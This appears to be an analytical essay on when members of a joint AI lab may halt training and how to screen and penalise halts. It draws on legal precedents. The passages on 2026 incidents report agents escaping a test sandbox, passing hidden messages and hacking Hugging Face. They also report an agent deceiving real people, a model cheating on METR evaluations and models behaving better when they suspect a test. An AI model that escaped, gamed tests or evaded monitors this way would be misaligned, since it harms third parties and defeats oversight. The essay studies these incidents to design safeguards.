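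Pugh and colleagues suggest estimating the harm of a vaccine suspension from, among other things, how many people's vaccinations it delays, how likely those people are to die if infected and how common the virus is. When the suspensions began, England was inviting people aged 56 and over. An infected person in their late fifties had about a 0.3% chance of dying, against 8.3% for someone over 80. A week's pause would therefore have done far more harm in a country that hadn't yet vaccinated its oldest people than in England. The harm of a training halt would similarly depend on the size of the lab's lead.

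### When a halt helps a less careful developer

The vaccine suspensions did harm because the vaccine protected people against a bigger danger. Training a model could also be protective if it kept a careful lab ahead of a reckless one. One way a pause can backfire, according to Bostrom, is that the work continues elsewhere, perhaps with "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states".

Let k be the extra chance of catastrophe that a halt causes by letting a reckless rival get ahead. If that dwarfs the other costs of a halt, H is k. Blocking a warranted halt still risks catastrophe with probability q, but it avoids k, so B is q − k. The lab should then honour every halt rather than block every halt only if

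p > k/q.

Suppose a halt has a 1% chance of making the lab lose its lead, and the rival is 10 percentage points more likely than the lab to cause a catastrophe. Then k is 0.1%, and if q is 1%, the threshold is 10%, ten times higher than in the first example. A lab where 70% of halts were warranted should still honour them all, but one where 2% were warranted would do better to block them all. If the chance of losing the lead were 10%, k would equal q, and stopping even a dangerous run would not reduce the overall risk of catastrophe.

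So B is larger than H unless the rival is close behind, much less careful and unlikely to stop for its own reasons. In 2026 the last condition didn't hold. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to disclose that it had paused some training. Anthropic had its own incidents to respond to, so this doesn't show that rivals would pause out of solidarity. But it paused even though, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it had rolled back its general pause commitment in February.

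A joint lab can also make k smaller. Members of the project Forethought proposes would ban frontier training outside it and do much larger training runs than anyone else, partly so that they could slow down without losing their lead. Forethought thinks that being able to pause "for a few months at a time" could be hugely valuable. But it also warns that an international project might be so bureaucratic that it falls behind its competitors, in which case k would be larger.

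The lab could tie the length of a permitted halt to its lead, letting members stop a run for a week when the nearest rival was a year behind but for only a day when it was a month behind. But estimates of a rival's progress would come largely from national intelligence agencies. In Forethought's project, the United States would probably have the best information and the most to gain from continuing, so the smaller members would have reason to doubt its warnings that a rival was catching up.

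## Whether a screen can be fast and accurate enough

A lab where 70% of halts are warranted is better off with no screen than with one that wrongly blocks even one warranted halt in 300. Whether any screen can be more accurate than that depends on whether the screeners have to decide only if a request is plainly baseless, or if the model is dangerous.

### Checking the request or testing the model

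To find out whether a request is baseless, the screeners can check that the test result it cites exists, that someone ran the test on the current model and not an older copy, and that engineers haven't already explained the result to the same member. A duty officer with access to the lab's logs could usually do this in an hour or two.

To find out whether the model is dangerous, the screeners have to experiment on it. If the danger is new, they may have to invent the experiment first, which can take weeks.

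Rerunning the test that raised the alarm is a compromise between speed and accuracy. It took 12 hours in the Dutch example. A rerun can expose a faulty test, but not a model that behaves well only the second time.

A check for baseless requests would rarely block a warranted halt, because a member that has seen a real danger can nearly always produce some evidence. It would also block few pretexts, since those usually come with some evidence. Suppose it stopped 10% of unwarranted halts instead of the 70% assumed earlier. The share of warranted halts it could block and still be worth using would fall by a factor of seven, to about 0.04% in a lab where 70% of halts are warranted. So even a very light check must almost never block a warranted halt, unless abuse is common.

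### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of how long each kind of answer takes. To test whether its models could find and exploit security flaws, the company ran them as agents (copies of a model that each use software tools to work on a task) in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

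| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By now agents have reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software server. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff link the activity to a security test and advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the server, takes it offline, and resumes the tests two days later |
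| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

If this had been a joint lab and a member had asked for a halt on 27 June, a check for baseless requests would have let the request through within hours, because the alert was genuine and staff had linked it to a particular test. A panel that had to decide whether the model was dangerous would probably have refused, since OpenAI's own staff looked at the evidence and saw no need to stop. OpenAI understood what its agents were capable of only 23 days later, after an attack on another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw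 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

The comparison isn't exact, because the attack came from a test rather than a training run. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents escaped in July through a different flaw. But the agents that rebuilt a secret message board on 8 July had been trained while an earlier board was still open, and halting their training earlier might have kept them from learning to use one.

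Once OpenAI was looking in the right place, it traced the attack in about a day. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. Explaining what the agents had done, and why, took another five weeks.

The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). They could not query the model, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal the answers to their test,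 but the investigators' report, in a passage that Perez quotes, concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored them.

#### Stopping before understanding

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, had a similar incident the same month. On 28 July its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff quickly found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and they ended every run of the test within an hour of the alert.

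Working out what had happened took hours and then days. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, including attempts to deceive real people. It still can't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. But to justify the stop, staff only needed to know that the code had gone to a real project, and they could check that almost at once.

A developer can sometimes restart without anyone settling how dangerous the model was. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Perez notes that access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The two sides could have argued about the risk for much longer than those 19 days. However, these models had already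 been released, and a joint lab may not find such a specific fault to fix in a half-trained model.

### How long outside testers need

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but developers often allow much less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also warns that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

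More time doesn't always produce a firm answer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

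METR trusted none of these numbers, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Experts running a screen could likewise answer a coarse question confidently even when their measurements differ by a factor of more than 20. They would have far more trouble with a model close to the threshold.

METR published these results on 26 June. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would catch worse tendencies too. The next day OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff decided against stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though the unreleased research model did most of it. METR had also cautioned that testing before release can't establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring,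 because that takes deep access to a developer's internal systems.

#### Models that recognise a test

Some models now notice when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, voiced such suspicions in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Models may also recognise tests without saying so.

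A model that behaves better when it suspects a test looks safer than it is, and screeners would then refuse a warranted halt. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that control robots, found some evidence of this. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, since the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In another episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to carry out a risky pour, and poured. Suspecting a test can therefore also make a model look more dangerous, and screeners might not be able to tell whether it had made the result better or worse.

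#### Measuring the screen's own error rate

Before relying on a screen, a lab would want to know how often it blocks warranted halts. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.3%, the lab would have to test the screen on about 1,000 models known to be dangerous, and the screeners would have to catch every one. Nobody has such a collection. If abuse were so common that the lab could tolerate blocking 34% of warranted halts, eight models would be enough.

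The lab could deliberately train small models to misbehave and include them in drills. This would be worth doing, mainly because it would expose a very bad screen with little effort. The lab would learn less from a perfect score, because the drill's designers can only plant dangers they have thought of.

Doing much of the screeners' work before anyone asks for a halt would probably help more. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work continuously inside AI companies, with about the same access as employees who do similar work. They expect this to speed up investigations, since the evaluators would already know the systems and have agreed the terms of access. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

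In a joint lab, resident evaluators could test each saved copy of the model during training, so they would have a baseline for comparison when a member raised an alarm. This might cut a four-week evaluation to several days, though nobody has tried it during a disputed halt. The evaluators would also be obvious targets for bribery or pressure, so members might want to choose them jointly.

### A court that approves nearly everything

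The United States has had a secret screen for wiretaps since 1978. The government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to listen in on a suspected spy or terrorist inside the country. The court's judges usually hear only the government's side, and from 1979 to 2012 they rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications.

Critics call the court a rubber stamp, but its defenders say that counting only rejections misses the applications it changes. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that the court's lawyers question applications and ask for changes, and that over three months about 24% of matters had changed substantially as a result. The court system began publishing its own figures after a reform in 2015. In 2017 the judges received 1,614 applications, denied 26 outright and 50 in part, and modified 391, or about 24%.

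None of this tells us how often the court was right. Few rejections might mean that judges approve whatever they receive, or that government lawyers have learned what the judges require and drop the weak cases. Reviews of individual files are better evidence. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the four applications that the court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found at least 17 significant errors or omissions. The judges couldn't correct for facts that the FBI had left out. (One politically explosive case can't give an error rate, of course.)

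Screeners in a joint lab would also depend on what a member chose to show them, but the lab's engineers could argue against the member's case. A high approval rate for halts would be just as hard to interpret. Over time, members would learn what kind of evidence wins approval, which would help honest and dishonest members alike.

American law also lets the attorney general start a wiretap in an emergency before a court rules, provided that he or she notifies a judge and applies for an order within seven days. Congress first allowed 24 hours, then extended the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008, which suggests that a day was too short even for lawyers who prepare such applications for a living. If the judge refuses, the wiretap has to end, and the government generally can't use what it heard as evidence. That removes much of what an official could gain by abusing the power. A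 joint lab has no equivalent remedy for a halt, because it can't restore lost training time.

### Screening private fraud suits

Under the False Claims Act, a private person who knows of fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money. The Justice Department screens these suits. Each one stays secret for 60 days while the department decides whether to take it over, but the department can ask for extensions and often takes two years or more to decide.

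The department joins fewer than a quarter of whistleblowers' suits. Nearly all of those bring in money, and most of the rest bring in nothing. These success rates would look good even if the department had picked its cases rather badly, because its investigators and bargaining power help a suit to succeed, and many whistleblowers give up once it declines.

A suit can continue after the department refuses to join it, so some of the department's mistakes come to light. In 2022 the drug company Biogen paid $900 million to settle allegations that it had paid kickbacks to doctors. The department had declined to join that suit, which a former Biogen employee pursued for ten years. If the refusal had ended the suit, nobody would have known it was worth $900 million.

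Engstrom, in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013), found "strikingly little theory or evidence" on how agencies screen private lawsuits in practice. He warns that agencies may lack the capacity to judge a case accurately, or may put political rewards first. Private suits also exist partly because companies may have too much influence over the agencies that police them, so letting an agency block the suits can defeat their purpose. Letting the other members of a joint lab screen a unilateral halt could defeat its purpose in the same way.

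A joint lab could copy the American arrangement and make its screen advisory. If the panel refused a request, the member could still halt the run, but it would have to justify itself in the later review without any presumption of good faith. The lab would then find out whether some of the refused halts had been warranted. But a government with a strong enough motive would ignore the panel, so the lab would have to rely on the penalty to prevent abuse.

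### When the screeners miss their deadline

A screen needs a rule for what happens if time runs out, and the rule determines which mistake the lab makes.

| If the deadline passes without a decision | Mistake the lab risks | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The requested halt does not take effect | A dangerous run continues | Test-ban treaty inspections |
| The requested halt takes effect | A safe run stops | Chemical weapons inspections |
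| A halt already in effect ends | A dangerous run restarts | US emergency wiretaps |

If it takes weeks to decide whether a model is dangerous, a panel with a deadline of hours will seldom be able to decide, and the default outcome will apply to most of the serious requests. A panel could recognise a baseless request within the chemical weapons treaty's 12 hours or the test-ban treaty's 96 hours, but both limits are far too short to investigate something like the events at OpenAI. A panel that felt obliged to rule anyway would probably refuse many warranted halts, because it would have seen no proof of danger.

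Members would also exploit whatever rule applied when the panel missed its deadline. If the halt then took effect, a government with a pretext could submit ten thousand pages of logs on a Friday night and wait. If the halt failed, members that wanted to continue training could stall. Stalling is usually the worse problem, because letting a dangerous run continue does far more harm than losing a few days to an unjustified halt, as long as halts have a time limit.

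On paper, OpenAI's defaults favour stopping. The company sets a 30-minute limit for dismissing top-priority alerts, and for Astra and similar models it introduced an alignment evaluation that blocks internal use until the model passes. The evaluation helps only if it is accurate, and a misaligned model that recognises it may pass.

When a time-limited halt is about to end, the panel may still not know whether the model is dangerous. The lab might then let the run restart once engineers have found and fixed the cause of the alarm, which they can often do in days. OpenAI did roughly this in July. It closed the holes it had found in its server on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on the 7th, but by the 9th an agent had found another way onto the internet. The managers in charge of the response hadn't yet realised that the agents were passing messages to one another. For a restart to be reasonably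 safe, the engineers would have to explain why the model was looking for a way out as well as how it got out, and OpenAI didn't have that explanation until late August.

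## Whether bad faith can be proved, and what sanctions do to honest members

Reviewers who judge a halt after it ends have weeks instead of hours, and they can rerun a test as often as they like. But to punish a government for halting on a pretext, they have to find out why it acted, and they can't learn that by rerunning the test.

A government could order a halt that is both biased and sincere. Suppose a member's own AI companies are six months behind the joint lab, and one of its experts sees the model hide a file during a test. The member's safety institute is alarmed, and its industry ministry welcomes a delay. The prime minister hears from both and orders a halt. She may not know which advice moved her, and a government that would gain from a delay also finds worrying results easier to believe.

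The documents that might settle whether a member halted training in bad faith, such as minutes, messages and intelligence reports, belong to that member, and a careful government would write down only its safety reasons. Another member might learn the truth by spying, but it could seldom show reviewers what it had found without exposing its source. The lab's own logs show how dangerous the run looked, but they are weak evidence of motive because a member looking for a pretext would wait for a bad test result before halting the run.

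### How large the penalty has to be

The rule that a penalty multiplied by the chance of proof must cover the gain comes from the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968. If a member gains g from a pretextual halt and the lab proves the pretext with probability r, the penalty S must satisfy

S ≥ g/r.

If the gain is 100 and the lab proves 5% of pretexts, the penalty has to be at least 2,000.

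Reviewers will sometimes also condemn a sincere halt. If they do so with probability e, an honest member that calls a halt faces an expected penalty of eS. With e at 1% and a penalty of 2,000, that is 20. When the lab sets the smallest penalty that deters, the expected penalty for a sincere halt is

eS = (e/r) × g.

The burden on honest members depends on how well the reviewers can tell sincere halts from pretexts. A smaller penalty would lighten that burden, but the lab would give up deterrence.

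| Chance of proving a pretext (r) | Chance of condemning a sincere halt (e) | Smallest penalty that deters a gain of 100 | Expected penalty for a sincere halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 20% | 4% | 500 | 20 |
| 5% | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |

In the last row the reviewers are only guessing, and an honest member expects to pay as much as a dishonest one.

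An expected penalty of 20 could deter an honest member from halting when it fears a smaller harm, but, like a fixed price for halting, it would hardly discourage a member that feared a catastrophe.

A penalty can deter honest members from halting over smaller dangers. Suppose each of the nine members would lose 200 from a break-in by the model and 10 from a halt. Without a penalty, a member should halt when it thinks the risk is above 5%, which is also the right threshold for the whole lab. With an expected penalty of 20, the member would lose 30 by halting, so it waits until the risk exceeds 15%. Between 5% and 15%, it doesn't halt, although the others would want it to. Many of the dangers members notice are likely to be this size, judging by the incidents of 2026.

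Real governments would probably be more timid than this. They may fear a 1% chance of losing 2,000 more than a certain loss of 20, especially if the verdict is public and the opposition can use it at the next election. Staying silent carries no comparable risk, since the lab wouldn't punish a member for not calling a halt.

Suppose that of 100 unwarranted halts, 90 are honest mistakes and ten are pretexts. At the rates in the example, reviewers would on average punish 0.5 pretexts and 0.9 honest mistakes. Nearly two-thirds of the members punished would therefore be innocent, and members would soon stop trusting the process.

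A fixed charge for every halt, like the one in Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, would have to be 100 to deter the same gain. On these numbers, a penalty for proven bad faith takes a fifth as much from an honest member on average, but the amount is much less predictable.

### How the European Court of Human Rights infers hidden motives

The inspection treaties penalise abusive requests, but nobody has made a request under either, so they offer no examples of how to prove abuse. The European Court of Human Rights has far more experience of judging governments' motives. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments to restrict people's rights for purposes the convention does not allow. A government may detain a suspect to stop him fleeing, for example, but not to silence him.

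The European Court of Human Rights long assumed that governments acted in good faith, and it demanded "incontrovertible and direct evidence" to the contrary. *The Travaux Préparatoires and Progressive Treaty Interpretation* (Finnerty and Çalı, 2025) lists only six cases before 2017 in which the Court found bad faith. The first, in 2004, depended on an extraordinary document from a state ministry, which showed that Russia had detained the businessman Vladimir Gusinskiy to make him sell his company.

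The Court changed its approach in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* in 2017. Georgia had arrested Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister, in May 2013. According to Kakhidze (2018), in *Enforcement of the ECtHR Grand Chamber Judgment Merabishvili v. Georgia*, officials secretly took him from his cell one night that December, and the chief prosecutor and the head of the prison service pressured him for information for other cases, including one against the former president, Mikheil Saakashvili.

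The government held nearly all the evidence about that night. According to the passage of the judgment quoted by OC Media, nobody recovered the footage from the prison cameras, and investigators did not interview the main people involved until almost three years later. The Court still accepted Merabishvili's account. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) explains that the Court no longer presumes good faith. It still requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but several strong and consistent inferences can supply that proof. If a government withholds material that only it has and can't justify the refusal, the Court may hold this against it.

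When a government had both a proper and an improper purpose, the Court asks which was predominant, meaning which one really motivated the authorities. If the legitimate purpose was stronger, the improper one is not a violation. The predominant purpose can change while the restriction lasts. The judges considered Merabishvili's detention justified at first, but found that obtaining information later became its main purpose.

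Merabishvili also claimed that the government had detained him to remove him from politics. The Court found his suspicion understandable, given the hostility between his party and the government and the timing of the arrest, but these did not satisfy it that this was the predominant purpose. The judges accepted the other hidden motive in the case because it was tied to a particular event, the night-time visit to his cell.

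Eight of the 17 judges in *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* dissented in part, in an opinion by Raimondi, Spano and colleagues. Finnerty and Çalı count them among the judges who wanted stricter proof of an ulterior purpose. Experienced judges with four years of evidence split almost evenly over whether a government had a hidden motive, so reviewers in a joint lab would often split too.

#### How many violations the Court has found

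The Court's guide, updated in February 2026, lists 28 judgments that found a violation of Article 18 and mentions a 29th elsewhere. Only six came before *Merabishvili*, so the Court has found violations far more often since it relaxed its demands on evidence, though it may also have received more cases of real abuse. Finnerty and Çalı count 80 judgments between 2004 and the end of 2024 in which applicants invoked the article. According to the guide's list, 26 of these, about a third, found a violation.

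Eleven of the 29 judgments concern Azerbaijan and seven concern Russia, partly because the Court gives weight to patterns. Russia arrested the opposition politician Alexei Navalny seven times in two years at peaceful gatherings. The judges considered the arrests as a sequence, and an explanation that had seemed plausible at first became less so as the arrests continued. After finding that Azerbaijan was systematically prosecuting its critics, they could treat later cases as part of the same pattern.

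The European Court of Human Rights no longer requires direct evidence of bad faith. In 2025 it relied on what its *All Updates* calls "cumulative circumstances" to find that Ukraine had prosecuted Artem Sytnyk, who had led the country's anti-corruption bureau, mainly to attack his integrity. Many claims still fail. The oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky lost his in 2013 because the possible political motives behind his prosecution didn't show that he would otherwise have escaped conviction. Strasbourg Observers describes another case, in which a Russian historian could not show that the state had prosecuted him because of his work.

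Critics think the test lets too much through. Finnerty had argued in *When is a State's Hidden Agenda Proven* (2023) that it raises the standard of proof and puts most of the burden on applicants. Finnerty and Çalı add that the convention forbids "any" improper purpose, and that its drafters wanted an early warning against dictatorship, whereas the Court mostly recognises abuse once it has become blatant. (Çalı advised the Turkish politician Selahattin Demirtaş in one of the leading cases, as the article discloses.)

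For a joint lab, the most useful part of this case law is that a purpose can change. Reviewers could accept that a member began a halt honestly and still condemn it for continuing the halt after the engineers had explained the alarm. That is easier to judge than what the member believed in the first hour, because once the engineers have explained the alarm, everyone knows what evidence the member has seen.

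Inferring bad faith from a member's refusal to hand over documents is more dangerous, because the member may be protecting an intelligence source. The inference would be fair only if the member had turned down a chance to show the documents to a few trusted reviewers.

A joint lab also has reason to demand better proof of bad faith than the European court does. If the court wrongly condemns a government, the government is embarrassed and may have to release a prisoner, but a lab that wrongly condemns a member makes every other member more hesitant to stop a dangerous run.

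### Asking first whether the claim was baseless

American antitrust law deals with hidden motives more cautiously. It generally can't punish companies for asking the government, including the courts, for things that hurt their competitors. The exception is a sham, meaning a lawsuit that a company brings only to harm a rival through the burden of the proceedings.

The modern test for sham lawsuits comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). Film studios sued a hotel operator for breach of copyright because it rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The operator replied that the suit was a sham meant to restrain competition. The studios lost their copyright claim but won on this point. The Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can be a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable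 litigant could realistically expect to win. A court may ask about the motive behind a suit only if it is baseless in this sense. The studios had an arguable case, so their intentions didn't matter, and the trial court was right to refuse the operator further evidence about them.

Asking whether a claim was reasonable before asking about motive protects honest litigants from wrong verdicts. It also spares those with reasonable claims from having to open their files or defend their private thoughts. In a joint lab, reviewers would first ask whether any reasonable member could have halted the run on the evidence available at the time. If so, the review would end there, and no government would have to hand over its cabinet papers.

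Requiring proof that a halt was baseless also protects skilled abusers. Justice Stevens agreed with the result in *Professional Real Estate Investors* but warned that some suits with a chance of success might still be shams. For instance, a company might sue over a trivial sum it could well win, knowing that the costs would ruin a small competitor. Similarly, a member of a joint lab could halt a run over a genuine but minor fault when a delay would hurt a rival most.

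A more recent case closely resembles a pretextual halt. Hotel developers in Hollywood accused a competitor of suing under California's environmental law to extract a settlement from them. The Ninth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the two-part test and held that the suits were legally protected. They would have been protected even if the developers were right about the competitor's motive.

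Under Article 18, then, a government can break the convention even though it had lawful grounds, if those grounds were a cover, whereas under the American test adequate grounds are a complete defence. The American rule seems better for halts. It allows pretexts based on real evidence of danger, which lose the lab some training time, but it leaves members free to act when they see such evidence. However, it is a weak deterrent. If only one pretext in 50 is so flimsy that no reasonable member would have relied on it, the penalty for a gain of 100 would have to be 5,000 to deter abuse. Honest members could accept that penalty if reviewers almost never called a reasonable halt baseless, but the lab might not be able to collect it from anybody.

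### When American courts had to punish weak claims

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure holds lawyers responsible for the court papers they sign, and its history is the closest thing to an experiment on how penalties affect honest claimants. Until 1983 judges looked for deliberate bad faith, which was hard to prove, and they rarely punished anyone. The 1983 version dropped that requirement. A lawyer who filed a claim without a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law now broke the rule, even if sincere, and the judge had to impose a sanction, usually payment of some of the other side's legal fees.

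Judges issued thousands of decisions under the new rule, and critics soon complained that it discouraged legitimate suits, especially civil rights suits. In 1989 a task force of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reported that, in its small sample, judges had granted 47% of the requests for sanctions against civil rights plaintiffs, compared with about 8% for other plaintiffs. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, studied five districts and did not find that judges singled out civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers. But in a large survey of federal litigators published in 1992, civil rights lawyers were especially likely to say that the rule had discouraged them from pursuing claims they believed in.

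This evidence is only suggestive. The new rule applied to every federal court at once, which left no comparison group, and nobody can count the suits that lawyers didn't file. Lawyers may also blame the rule when they drop cases that were weak anyway.

The committee that revised the rule in 1993 took several of the complaints seriously. The rule had fallen more heavily on plaintiffs than on defendants. It caused trouble for people with novel legal arguments and for those who needed documents from the other side to check their suspicions. It also gave lawyers little reason to drop a claim once they realised it was wrong, since dropping it could look like an admission.

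Small members of a joint lab would be in much the same position as those plaintiffs. A founder without its own data centre depends on the lab's staff for logs and test results, so it often can't confirm a suspicion before it acts. The first member to notice a new kind of danger would also have a novel argument, with no accepted test to support it. A penalty for halting without enough evidence would fall hardest on small members and on halts over new kinds of danger.

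The 1993 version let judges decide whether to impose a sanction and limited any sanction to what deterrence required. It also requires a party that wants sanctions to show its request to the other side first, which then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the disputed paper without penalty. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people could now knowingly file reckless claims without risking a penalty, because they could withdraw them whenever somebody complained.

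Judges seem to like the result. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed 278 of them in 2005, more than 80% thought the rule was right as it stood, and about 85% supported the period for withdrawal. But about four in five judges had also approved of the old rule when the center asked around 1990. Judges see only the suits that people file, so they can't easily tell when a rule deters people from suing. The other members of a joint lab would have the same difficulty with halts. The House of Representatives has voted several times to make sanctions mandatory again, but the Senate has never agreed.

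#### A chance to withdraw a halt

A joint lab could adopt the withdrawal period with a much shorter deadline. Once engineers had shown a member why they thought its alarm was false, the member might have six hours to lift the halt without further review. Honest members would often accept, which would also improve the odds for those who remained.

In the earlier example of 100 unwarranted halts, 90 were honest mistakes and ten were pretexts. If 80 of the honest members and two of the dishonest ones withdraw, reviewers have ten honest mistakes and eight pretexts left to judge. If they prove 5% of the pretexts and wrongly condemn 1% of the mistakes, they will condemn on average 0.4 dishonest members and 0.1 honest ones. Four in five of those punished would then be guilty, compared with about one in three if nobody withdrew.

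Scalia's objection applies more strongly to halts than to lawsuits, because a member that withdraws a pretextual halt after a day has already delayed training by a day, whereas a lawyer who withdraws a reckless claim after 21 days has gained little. The lab could limit each member to one withdrawal without penalty in each stage of training. It would also have to get the engineers' explanation to the member quickly, because if the explanation took three days, an abuser would gain three days of delay.

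#### False reports by whistleblowers

Employees who report wrongdoing resemble members that call halts. Some are right, some are honestly mistaken, and a few are trying to save their jobs. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. EU countries must punish people who knowingly report falsehoods. According to the directive's preamble, the reporter's motive is irrelevant, so a worker who exposes a real fraud out of spite keeps the protection. A joint lab that followed this approach would punish a member for inventing or falsifying evidence, which reviewers can check, and ignore why it wanted the run to stop.

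A laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) compared protecting employees who believe their reports are true with protecting only those whose reports are correct. Participants played employers who could break the law, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Protecting those who reported brought in more reports, but it also gave unproductive employees, who expected to lose their jobs, a reason to make unfounded ones. Prosecutors then have less reason to take any single report seriously.

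Unfounded reports would harm a joint lab too, because members that have sat through several false alarms may dismiss the next one. But an experiment with students and small payments can't show how a government would behave when the penalty is diplomatic humiliation. It supports the claim that protected people make more unfounded reports better than it supports any estimate of how many honest reports a penalty would deter.

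### Judging a halt by what the member did

Reviewers could look at what a government did before, during and after the halt, rather than at what it was thinking. Some of this evidence comes from records the lab already has or could collect by agreement.

| What reviewers could check | Why it points to a pretext | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The member sped up its own AI programme during the halt | It used the delay to catch up | It had planned the expansion months before |
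| Its own developers carry on despite the same test result | It doesn't believe the result is dangerous | The joint lab's model is much more capable |
| It lifted the halt after winning an unrelated concession | It was bargaining | The engineers fixed the fault on the same day |
| Its halts keep coinciding with votes or rivals' deadlines | It chose the dates for advantage | New test results arrive at the same times |

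Evidence about the member's own programme is the most promising, because it relates directly to the gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of members who halt on a pretext speed up their own work during the halt, and that 2% of honest members happen to do so. If the lab penalised every such speed-up, a penalty of 250 would deter a gain of 100, and the expected penalty for a sincere halt would be 5, a quarter of what honest members faced when reviewers had to prove motive.

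Members would learn to avoid behaviour that reveals bad faith, but a government that calls a halt to catch up could escape detection only by giving up the attempt. The lab could also require any member that halts the joint run to stop comparable work at home until the halt ends. This would remove most of the gain from a bad-faith halt without any finding of guilt.

The requirement to stop the same work at home would suit some dangers badly. A member that thinks a training method is dangerous should be willing to stop using it everywhere, but one that fears a thief is copying the joint lab's weights has no reason to stop anything at home. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a government could classify its programme or have a friendly company do the work. In Forethought's project the founders would ban frontier training outside the lab, so a member caught doing it would have broken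 the agreement whether or not it had called a halt. The requirement would do nothing about a member that had no programme of its own and called a halt only to win a concession.

Trade law provides a precedent for comparing a government's measures with each other. Australia long banned imports of uncooked salmon, saying that they could bring in fish diseases. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's judges noted that Australia allowed imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk, and concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. They relied on this inconsistency and the lack of a proper risk assessment, and did not need an official's admission that the ban protected salmon farmers. A joint lab could likewise ask whether the halting member's own companies had approved a model that showed the same behaviour. The comparison only works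 if the models are similarly capable, and a lab that builds the most capable models in the world will often have no comparable model.

The timing of a member's halts is weaker evidence of bad faith than it appears. Members raise alarms when new results arrive, and the lab is likely to schedule important votes for the same moments. Suppose those votes take up six weeks of the year, and a member's four halts all fall within those weeks. If halts came at random, the chance of this would be (6/52)^4, or about one in 5,600, but the shared timing would make it higher. Reviewers who searched the records of nine members for any suspicious coincidence would also be almost certain to find one. They would do better to decide in advance which patterns count as evidence, and to compare a member's halts with those of other members at the same stage of training.

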